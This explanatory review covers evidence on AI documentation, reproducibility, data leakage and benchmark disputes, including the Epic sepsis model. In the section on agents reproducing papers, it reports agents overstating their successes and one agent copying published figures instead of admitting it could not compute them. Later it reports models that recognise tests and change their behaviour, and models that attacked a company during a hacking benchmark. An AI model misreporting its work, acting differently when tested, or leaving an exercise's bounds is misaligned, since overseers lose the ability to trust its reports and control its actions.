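A person who has chosen a model still needs to know when to doubt it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) introduced 418 people in the UK to a program that estimates whether a mark on the skin is melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Each person then rated their trust in 15 of the program's predictions and estimated how accurate the predictions were. The researchers wanted this trust to be well calibrated, meaning that it matches the program's real performance. For example, someone who rates their trust at 70 out of 100 trusts the program too much if it is right in half of the cases.

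Participants received one of five introductions. The shortest contained no example predictions, and others included confident predictions, uncertain ones or both. The fullest also warned about the program's limits, showing that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, although the skin was the same.

The warning had small and inconsistent effects. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the program's performance. The group given the warning differed significantly from the group given the shortest introduction in the calibration of trust on three of the six measures, and in the calibration of accuracy estimates on four. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference between the groups disappeared once the researchers allowed for how trusting people had been beforehand. Calibration did not visibly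 improve over the 15 cases.

The researchers conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust in the predictions was, and the introduction explained only about 3% more. But part of this gap probably comes from how calibration is calculated. If everyone rated their trust at 70 whatever they saw, people whose cases had 70% accuracy would be perfectly calibrated, and people whose cases had 50% accuracy would be 20 points off. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%, which suggests that the cases influenced trust only slightly more than the introduction did.

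The participants also did not have to make any decisions, such as whether to see a doctor or stay at home, so a person with badly calibrated trust might still have acted sensibly.

Another experiment came closer to measuring use. Sixty people worked with an AI teammate on a fast-paced surveillance task. Before the mission, some read documentation about the AI, some practised alongside it and some had no preparation. Both kinds of preparation helped people form sophisticated strategies sooner, and those who read the documentation adopted them fastest. The most valuable information was about how the AI made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than a person.

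But the readers also avoided risks, which kept them from reaching high scores. People who had practised with the AI learned much of the same information by watching it and were more willing to experiment, though they felt they understood its inner workings less well. Caution lowers the score in an exercise that rewards boldness, but a hospital may want a warning about a sepsis alert to make its staff more cautious. The researchers recommended combining documentation with training and free practice. A newspaper, for example, could have its moderators read the classifier's card and then run the software for a week without letting it hide any comments.

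### The outcomes nobody has measured

None of these researchers followed a buyer through a real purchase or observed how an organisation used a documented model afterwards. They have a good deal of evidence about which documents people prefer, and some about how people choose when labels are short and true. They have very little evidence on whether users stay within a model's limits, and none on whether documentation prevents harm. It is also unknown how many people open a typical model card before downloading the model.

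One reason is that a convincing study would have to be large. Once the source attributes are no longer compulsory, researchers could collect the same facts about competing sepsis alerts and give them to a randomly chosen half of a group of hospital purchasing committees. If 40% of committees chose a poor alert without the facts and 30% did so with them, the researchers would need about 350 committees in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An effect on patients would be even harder to detect, because many would have the same outcome whichever alert their hospital bought.

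Evidence from older markets is more encouraging. *When Life Gives You AI* reviews research that found prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to cleaner restaurants. Public report cards on health care changed what patients chose and how providers behaved, but they also gave providers a reason to avoid patients who were likely to do badly. An AI developer required to publish an accuracy figure could similarly test its model on easier cases.

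## Whether documentation makes results reproducible

A reader who doubts a published score can rerun the original materials, rebuild the system from its description or test the finding on new data. To rescore a finished model, a second team needs only the model, the test data and the scoring method. To train the model again, the team needs much more:

| Information | Why it matters | Where a reader may find it |
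|---|---|---|
| Exact data, including how the authors cleaned and divided them | A different division between training and test data gives a different test | Datasheets ask for it; model cards may give only a general description |
| Code | It contains choices that the written description leaves out | A public repository, if the authors share one |
| Settings, such as the length of training | Poor settings can make a good method look bad | Partly in model cards, more fully in configuration files |
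| Random seed | It fixes the model's starting values and the order of the training examples | The code, if anywhere |
| Hardware and software versions | Old code may fail to run or give slightly different numbers | Often incomplete |
| Model version | Two versions with the same name can behave differently | Model cards |

A random seed is the number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers. If Jigsaw retrained version 5 of its toxicity classifier with a new seed, the scores would probably change slightly. That change would hardly matter for a claim that version 5 treats identity terms far better than version 1, but it could overturn a claim based on a difference of half a percentage point. Neither the standard model card nor the datasheet has an entry for the seed.

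Research papers often leave out hardware details. For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) needed to know how much computing power it would take to repeat an experiment from each of 100 recent papers. They could take the figure directly from only 20 and had to estimate it for the other 80.

### Rebuilding a method from its description

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tested how often a reader can reproduce a paper's results from its written description. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to program the methods in 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the authors' code. An attempt generally counted as a success if the new program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. Raff succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

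Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and checked which were associated with successful reproduction. Papers that stated their settings were reproduced more often, as were papers with more tables, which give a second team exact numbers to aim for. Papers with more equations per page were reproduced less often. Code release made no significant difference to whether these attempts succeeded, so a public repository does not indicate that the written description is complete.

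Readability had the strongest relationship with successful reproduction. Raff measured it by the number of readings a paper needed before the program was mostly written, and reproduced every paper that needed only one. But this measure is partly circular, because a method that is hard to reproduce will also require more readings.

Raff wrote to the authors of 50 papers with questions:

| Contact with the authors | Papers | Reproduced |
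|---|---|---|
| An author replied | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| Nobody replied | 24 | 1 (4%) |
| No contact | 205 | 139 (68%) |

The replies may have supplied details missing from the papers, in which case many attempts failed because the research was poorly documented, not because it was unsound. However, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help. Raff adds that a reply may simply have encouraged more effort to reproduce the results.

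Also, one person made all the attempts, chose the papers out of personal interest, and reproduced none of those on fairness or Bayesian methods. Someone with a different background might have succeeded with different papers.

### Sharing the code and data

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, compared papers whose authors had shared both code and data with papers whose authors had shared only data. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight of the 30 because they could not get the data or hardware. They spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22, using the original code where it was public and writing their own where it was not.

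| Shared materials | Papers | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Gundersen and colleagues partly or fully reproduced 86% of the papers that shared code and data, compared with 33% of those that shared only data. If sharing code made no difference, a gap this large in the first group's favour would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But the original researchers chose what to share, and careful teams may be both more willing to publish their code and more likely to have sound results.

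The standard for success was also lenient. Gundersen and colleagues judged each paper on the experiments they completed. They left at least one experiment incomplete for every paper that came with code, and for one of those papers they completed one experiment out of ten.

The researchers concluded that good documentation matters for data but not for code. They could not reproduce any of the five studies where the dataset they found online did not match the one in the paper, or any of the four that did not explain how the data was divided into training and test sets. But they reproduced all four studies whose code did not specify a random seed.

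The conclusion about data is plausible, since a team with the wrong dataset is running a different experiment. The conclusion about code is weaker. Researchers can notice a missing seed only when the code is shared, so the studies with this fault already had that advantage. Only one study had poorly documented code, which is far too few to show that documenting code doesn't matter.

Raff succeeded more often without any code than Gundersen and colleagues did with data only, probably in large part because he had more time. He could return to a paper for years, and one success took four and a half years, while Gundersen and colleagues stopped after 40 hours. A clear description can be enough for a patient expert, and code mainly saves that expert from guessing. But code alone isn't enough. Gundersen and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which researchers ran shared code and could repeat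 only 25%, 26% and 32% of the results.

According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the share of empirical AI papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The study then estimates how many papers are reproducible by applying Gundersen's rates of 86% and 33% to the whole field. These rates come from 7 and 15 papers, so their 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%. Nobody has measured a rise in reproducibility to match the rise in sharing.

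### The NeurIPS checklist and code policy

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tried to improve reproducibility in 2019 with a programme that Pineau and colleagues describe. The conference expected researchers to submit code for accepted papers with new algorithms, but did not require it. All authors had to complete a checklist on items such as their data, settings and error bars. NeurIPS also invited volunteers to try to reproduce the results of accepted papers.

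The share of accepted papers with code rose from less than 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The policy may have helped, but sharing was already increasing across the field, and there was no comparison group of papers without the policy. Industry authors often supplied their code only with the final version. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme made the papers better.

For 97% of submissions, authors answered on the checklist that the paper clearly described its mathematical setting, algorithm or model. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Oddly, authors said they had clearly defined the statistics they used in 87% of the papers, yet said error bars did not apply to their results in 36%.

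The conference could check authors' answers to one question against what reviewers saw. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. The remaining 28.5% may still have included code, since a reviewer could easily miss a link. Pineau and colleagues left open how accurate the answers to the other questions were.

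Iversen, Nasri and colleagues have since compared papers with their code on a larger scale in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They built AuditOwl, a language-model system that reads a paper, inspects its code and looks for contradictions, and ran it on 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025. It could retrieve code for 87 of them, but it located the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. It reported 609 discrepancies, many of them cases where code was missing or the method differed from the paper's description.

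Eleven researchers examined 120 of the discrepancies and judged two incorrect and ten trivial. This suggests that most of the reported problems are real, but it doesn't show that AuditOwl found most of the problems that exist. In a related test, the best language models detected only 46.7% of known discrepancies between papers and code. AuditOwl may also have failed to locate code that existed. Even so, an author who truthfully ticks "code provided" may have provided much less than another team needs to reproduce the results.

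Volunteers continue to reproduce papers through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. *MLRC 2026* (2026) is now an official part of NeurIPS and has accepted 16 papers. Volunteers have studied only a small fraction of NeurIPS papers. In 2019, they signed up to reproduce 173, about an eighth of those accepted.

### Data leakage

Some people objected to the NeurIPS code policy because anyone who reruns code will repeat any mistakes in it. One common mistake is data leakage, in which a model uses information during training or testing that it would not have in real use, which inflates its score.

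Suppose that Jigsaw tests a toxicity classifier on 1,000 comments. Because people often repost the same comments, 400 of the 1,000 also appear in the training data. The classifier has memorised these and gets them all right, but it is right about only 70% of comments it has never seen:

| Test comments | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | 400 | 400 |
| New | 600 | 420 |
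| Total | 1,000 | 820 |

The model card would report an accuracy of 82%, and an engineer who ran the same test would also get 82%, but a newspaper that used the classifier on new comments would get 70%. The 82% figure would be reproducible but still wrong, and better documentation of the seed or the hardware would only help people repeat the error.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups. The first group arises when researchers don't keep the test data separate from the training data, as with the reposted comments. This can also happen when they fill in missing values using averages from the whole dataset, because those averages contain information about the test cases.

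In the second group, the model has information it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Such a model will score well but is useless for finding undiagnosed patients.

In the third group, the test cases differ from the cases the claim is about. For example, a study may claim to predict gene mutations in new patients but test the model on different images of patients who were also in the training set. A forecasting study may train its model on data from after the events it is supposed to forecast.

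Kapoor and Narayanan's journal version (2023) counts 294 affected papers in 17 fields, including medicine, genomics and computer security. By May 2024, their running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These figures do not show what share of research is affected, because they come from reviews that had already found errors. The counts are also likely too low, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

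Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars themselves. They found 12 papers that tested a model on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of these claimed that complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. All four had leakage. After they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers. In the fourth, the gap in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

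All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals, and nobody could have found the errors by reading the text. The errors became visible because the authors shared their materials. The best argument for sharing code and data may be that it lets critics show when a result is wrong, even though it does not show that a result is right.

### Model info sheets

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed the model info sheet, based partly on model cards, to prevent leakage. In it, authors must argue that the test data played no part in training, that the model's use of each piece of information was legitimate, and that the test cases represent the population the claim is about. An info sheet for the paper on blood pressure would have required a justification for using the patients' prescriptions.

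Kapoor and Narayanan say these sheets would make the leakage in all four civil war papers detectable, but they did not test whether authors who fill in a sheet notice their own mistakes. An author who doesn't know about the reposted comments will honestly write that the training and test sets are separate. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a false answer could reassure reviewers, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. An info sheet still gives a critic a precise claim to test. No company in the Foundation Model Transparency Index adequately disclosed even the overlap between its training data and its test questions.

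### AI agents that repeat experiments

Few researchers will spend a week checking someone else's paper. AI agents, which can install software, run code and fix errors on their own, now do much of this work. They are already good at rerunning analyses when the data and code are complete. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the anonymised data and code from 54 papers in fields such as political science and psychology. Anthropic's Claude Code answered 93.4% of 221 tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's Codex were 62.1% and 35.8%.

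Many of the programs did not run at first, because they needed missing software or referred to folders on the author's computer. Claude Code solved these problems every time. In 2024, the best agent completed only 19% of the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, a similar test. The new figures measure what agents can do with good materials, not how reproducible social science is, because Alizadeh and colleagues had excluded results they could not reproduce themselves.

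Ten of the tasks were impossible because some data or code was missing, and the correct answer was to say so. Both agents recognised all ten without access to the papers. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the papers, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that it could not calculate one. Documentation can therefore make a check less independent. A conference that uses agents to verify results should probably hide the expected answer until the agent has given its own.

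Salunkhe and colleagues tested agents on papers whose authors had released different amounts of material. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and selected one central result from each. Four agents then tried to reproduce it:

| What the authors released | Papers | Share reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 27% |
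| Data, but no code | 33 | 15% |

The pattern resembles the one Gundersen found, but in much more recent papers. This evidence has the same weakness, since authors chose what to release. The strongest agent overall did significantly better with complete materials than without code, but its success rates in the first two groups were too close to distinguish. None of the four agents used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the figures probably understate what the best agents can do.

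The most common mistake was writing a program from the paper's description without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Another problem was that, for seven papers, the published model card or configuration file gave a different setting from the paper, so an agent that followed the wrong document could run the wrong experiment.

Agents also overstated their own success. They claimed to have reproduced 128 results, but an auditing model that examined their files confirmed only 73 reproductions. One agent, based on MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 successes but had only 10. Human graders mostly agreed with the auditor.

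Agents do even worse when they have to reproduce everything in a demanding task. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best agent earned 59% of the available credit but fully completed only 13 tasks. Agents often built plausible models and ran simulations, but were weakest at validating the results.

### What checking now costs

Runs in the study by Salunkhe and colleagues cost an average of $12.21 each for the agent and its computing time. Most runs failed, so each confirmed reproduction cost $66. At the same price per run, one attempt at each of the 3,414 papers in the collection they sampled would cost about $42,000. That would be cheap for a large conference, but the real figure would be higher because they favoured experiments that needed little computing power.

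Reproducing a whole paper costs far more. SAI, a company whose co-founder Chenhao Tan teaches at the University of Chicago, examined all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026, another leading conference. The Chinese news article *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that the median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900 and 17 papers cost more than $100,000. SAI completed 105 reproductions, but confirmed more than 80% of a paper's claims in only eight cases. Common problems included missing files, broken software and incomplete instructions.

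A larger project, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, invited volunteers to use coding agents to check the main claims of every paper from the conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports results for 2,226 papers, which 1,221 participants examined in 19 days. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, full reproductions of 266 (12%), and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%.

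Some of the papers had real errors, including a flawed theorem and a program that did not implement the formula in the text. But different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some supposed errors were mistakes by the people or agents checking them. A failed reproduction is hard to interpret. In Salunkhe's study, 76 runs followed the right procedure but did not match the published number. Because no human team repeated the same experiments, the researchers could not tell how much of the mismatch came from the agent, the hardware, chance or the original paper.

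Agents are cheap enough that a conference can start thousands of checks, so the scarce resource is now the experts who must decide which failures are the authors' fault. Good documentation makes that decision easier because, when it specifies the exact data, settings and software, an agent is less likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the result.

### Models that change or disappear

Agents cannot rerun an experiment if the model is no longer available. Many researchers now study commercial language models that they can reach only over the internet, and the companies that run these models can change or withdraw them. A paper that gives only the product's name may not identify which version the researchers used. SAI found that some of the ICML papers depended on public models that had since gone offline.

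Gundersen and colleagues warn that results from large language models without public code or training data may be almost impossible to reproduce independently. Outsiders who can see only a model's answers also cannot investigate what causes an effect. This lack of access is a broader problem than a model's withdrawal, since it applies even while the model is on sale.

Cost can be an obstacle too. Hugging Face told participants in its project that access to commercial models was the main expense of a real reproduction for some papers. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that needed a paid or closed service, which removed 15 of the papers they had checked by hand. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence about research on the most widely used AI systems.

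Researchers can reduce this problem by recording the exact model version, the date, the full prompts and the settings, and by saving every answer. Other people can then repeat the analysis even if they can't repeat the experiment. Salunkhe and colleagues did this for their study. A new run of the same agents would go differently, but anyone can download the saved runs and grade them again.

If Jigsaw withdrew version 1 of its classifier, for example, the newspaper's engineer could no longer submit the test sentences to it. With a saved file of each sentence's score, the engineer could still recalculate the AUC for comments containing the word "gay" and catch any arithmetic error. But the engineer could not try new sentences, or confirm from the file alone that version 1 had produced those scores.

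## What a document cannot establish about the system it describes

A hospital that buys a sepsis alert on the strength of its documentation relies on five claims. However carefully the developer words the document, it cannot settle any of them, because each depends on something outside the text:

| Claim | Why wording cannot settle it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The reported figures are right | A wrong figure looks the same as a correct one | Someone else runs the same test on the same model |
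| The developer left out no unfavourable results | Readers cannot see a missing result | A comparison with a list of tests that the developer filed before running them |
| The results hold at this hospital | The developer tested the software on other patients | External validation on the hospital's own patients |
| Nobody missed an important failure | The author can describe only failures that somebody has found | Outsiders look for failures, and hospitals record errors in use |
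| The software in use is the software described | The developer can change the software without changing the document | The same test on the installed version |

An honest and careful developer can make sure that the document has correct figures, leaves nothing out and matches the current version of the system. But readers cannot tell from the text whether the developer was honest. And even an honest developer can be wrong about patients on whom it has never tested the system, or about failures it has never imagined.

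### Whether the figures are right

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published test results for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and changed several of them the same afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page:

| Result | First version | Later that afternoon | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
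| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model presents something false as fact. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI explained that most results vary by a few points with the exact version of the model and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the page gave its best estimates. Some of the changes fit that explanation. OpenAI also raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test, which gave it no commercial advantage. But chance doesn't explain why both hallucination rates fell and then returned to exactly their original values. OpenAI more likely had two sets of results and switched between them.

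Anyone who read the page only once would have seen one precise figure and no sign of another. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's system card did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Readers need that number to judge the change, because a fall from 4.2% to 2% would be too large to put down to chance in a test of 1,000 questions but could easily be luck in a test of about 100.

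The best check on a figure is for someone else to run the test. OpenAI's page lists a score of 99.99% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness (a set of tools for completing the tasks) and 63% with the standard one. Its tests therefore confirmed OpenAI's figure and showed how much it depended on the tools.

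Outsiders often lack the information for such a check. Reuel and colleagues collected published test results for their website, and 78% of those results leave out at least one detail of the set-up, most often the limit on the length of the model's answers.

### Whether the developer left out bad results

Suppose that a model's true accuracy on a test is 70%, and that its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that about two-thirds of runs fall between 68% and 72%. The developer runs the test ten times and publishes the best score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

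70% + 1.54 × 2% ≈ 73%

The more often the developer runs the test, the better the model looks:

| Number of runs | Average best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.1% |
| 5 | 72.3% |
| 10 | 73.1% |
| 100 | 75.0% |

A developer whose model is right 70% of the time can test it repeatedly and truthfully report a single run that scored 73%. A rival whose model is right 72% of the time, and who publishes the average of all its runs, will seem to be one point behind when it is two points ahead.

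In tests of dangerous abilities, a low score looks better, and a developer who reported only the lowest of ten runs would show a score of about 67% on average. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe the related practice of reporting only how a model performs with its safeguards on. This makes the model seem less dangerous than it will be once somebody gets around the safeguards.

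An outsider can correct an inflated score but will find it hard to prove that the developer selected it. Ten new runs would average close to 70%, but a developer that ran the test only once would score 73% or more about one time in 15 by luck. Selection is easier to detect across many tests. If a developer's score is higher than the outsiders' average on all of 20 tests, luck is not a plausible explanation, although a difference in the set-up might be.

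Even if the developer published every run, readers would have to trust that the list was complete. A safer approach is for the developer to file its plan, including the number of runs, with someone else before testing, so that readers can compare the plan with the results.

Some developers disclose that they select their scores. OpenAI's page on Astra has a note that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort is roughly how much computation the model spends on an answer. The maximum partly reflects a real advantage, since a customer who pays for more effort may get better answers. But the highest of several scores will also include some luck, and readers cannot tell how much without seeing the other scores.

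### Whether the results hold elsewhere: the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018, it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's internal documents, and results it had published with some health systems, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

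In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the university's own hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The AUC was 0.63, much closer to guessing (0.5) than Epic's figures were. At the threshold the hospitals used, which was within the range Epic suggested, the results were as follows:

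| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

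Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh criticized Epic's definition as imprecise and of little clinical use, but did not accuse the company of getting its analysis wrong. A hospital could therefore have read a correct figure and still misjudged what the software would do for its patients.

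The model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so a model given the order can "predict" a case the doctor has recognised. This is data leakage, as in the study of high blood pressure. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they left out predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness.

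### Epic's reply

In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic responded that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. The company also said that the researchers had used a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would cause fewer false alarms.

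A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds. Tuning might have helped, but the study could not show by how much.

Epic also denied that the model was secret, since its customers could see the full formula, the accuracy figures and information about training. This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but a formula shows a hospital only how the software calculates a score. The hospital has to compare the score with what happened to its patients to learn how often it is right.

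Other researchers also found problems with the model. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that it caught only 14.7% of cases in two Texas emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Neither Epic's figures nor Michigan's 0.63 therefore applied to every hospital, and another hospital would still have needed to test the model on its own patients.

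### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic said it began the work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. If so, the study's publication cannot have prompted the work. Epic adopted an international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, and let each hospital train the model on its own past patients.

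Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. They had learned in a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic that the company's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Their results were similar on the whole, but varied more:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
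|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic had clearly improved the model, and this time an outside test largely supported its figures. But no document from Epic could have given Michigan the right threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases. Michigan's AUC also leaves out 30% of its sepsis cases because those patients became ill within an hour of the first evaluation and had no blood count. Epic considers such early scores unreliable without one.

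The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. If an alert leads a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to count as a sepsis case, because the definition depends partly on those orders. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals, the AUC of the model's second version was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used. The model and patients were the same, so a developer could report any of the three figures accurately.

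Many organisations kept using the first version after better evidence became available. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version.

### Whether everyone missed a failure

A developer can list the failures it knows about and describe how it looked for others, but it cannot list failures nobody has found. Testing can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. If testers put 1,000 questions to a chatbot and get no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. A service that answers a million such questions a day could still give up to 3,000 dangerous answers in that time.

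The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the questions people will ask, and that the model responds to both in the same way. Neither is certain. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, point out that models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. Anthropic has reported this in its own models and acknowledges that it can reduce confidence in the results. Repeating the test will not help if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

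In an older example, Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it, so anyone who repeated the test would have got the same reassuring result. Researchers found the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. With AI, this can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because a model may learn by itself to distinguish tests from real use.

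A test can also measure the wrong thing. Forlini mentions a July 2026 incident, centred on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym, in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face. A score on such a benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking, but not whether it will stay within the exercise.

The most useful evidence comes from people who look for failures where the developer did not, and from records of what goes wrong in use. A single confirmed failure is enough to disprove a claim that the system has none, though finding none for a year would not prove the claim.

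### Whether the product is the system described

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had claimed a score of over 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark at "aggressive" computing settings, when rival models scored about 2%. The research institute Epoch AI, which had developed the benchmark, then tested the released model and measured about 10%.

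An OpenAI employee explained that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. This explanation is well supported. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* confirms that the released version differed from the one its researchers had tested earlier, and that customers could not buy the same amount of computing power. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's. The 25% figure may well have been correct, but it was for a system customers could not use.

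Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290, which could explain part of the gap. It cannot explain the whole gap if the larger set contained the smaller one. A model that solved a quarter of the 180 problems would have solved 45, so even if it had failed every additional problem, it would have scored 15.5% on the 290. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the model, its tools, its computing power or luck. Outsiders cannot work out the share of each because they cannot run the December version.

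Readers had another reason for caution. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems and had access to their solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back. This access does not prove that OpenAI used the problems in training, and a smaller model's lower score is no evidence that it did. A test on the held-back set would address that suspicion directly.

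In the same month, a similar dispute arose over Meta's Llama 4. Meta had advertised the model's high ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. But the version ranked there was not the one that developers could download. BusinessGhana reports that Meta admitted this, while Forlini reports that Meta denied using an internal version to artificially boost its scores. The two reports are compatible if Meta accepted that the versions differed but denied any intention to mislead. Even then, a developer who chose the downloadable model because of the ranking would have relied on a different version's results. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, though it is unclear from that word alone which results he meant or how they were fudged.

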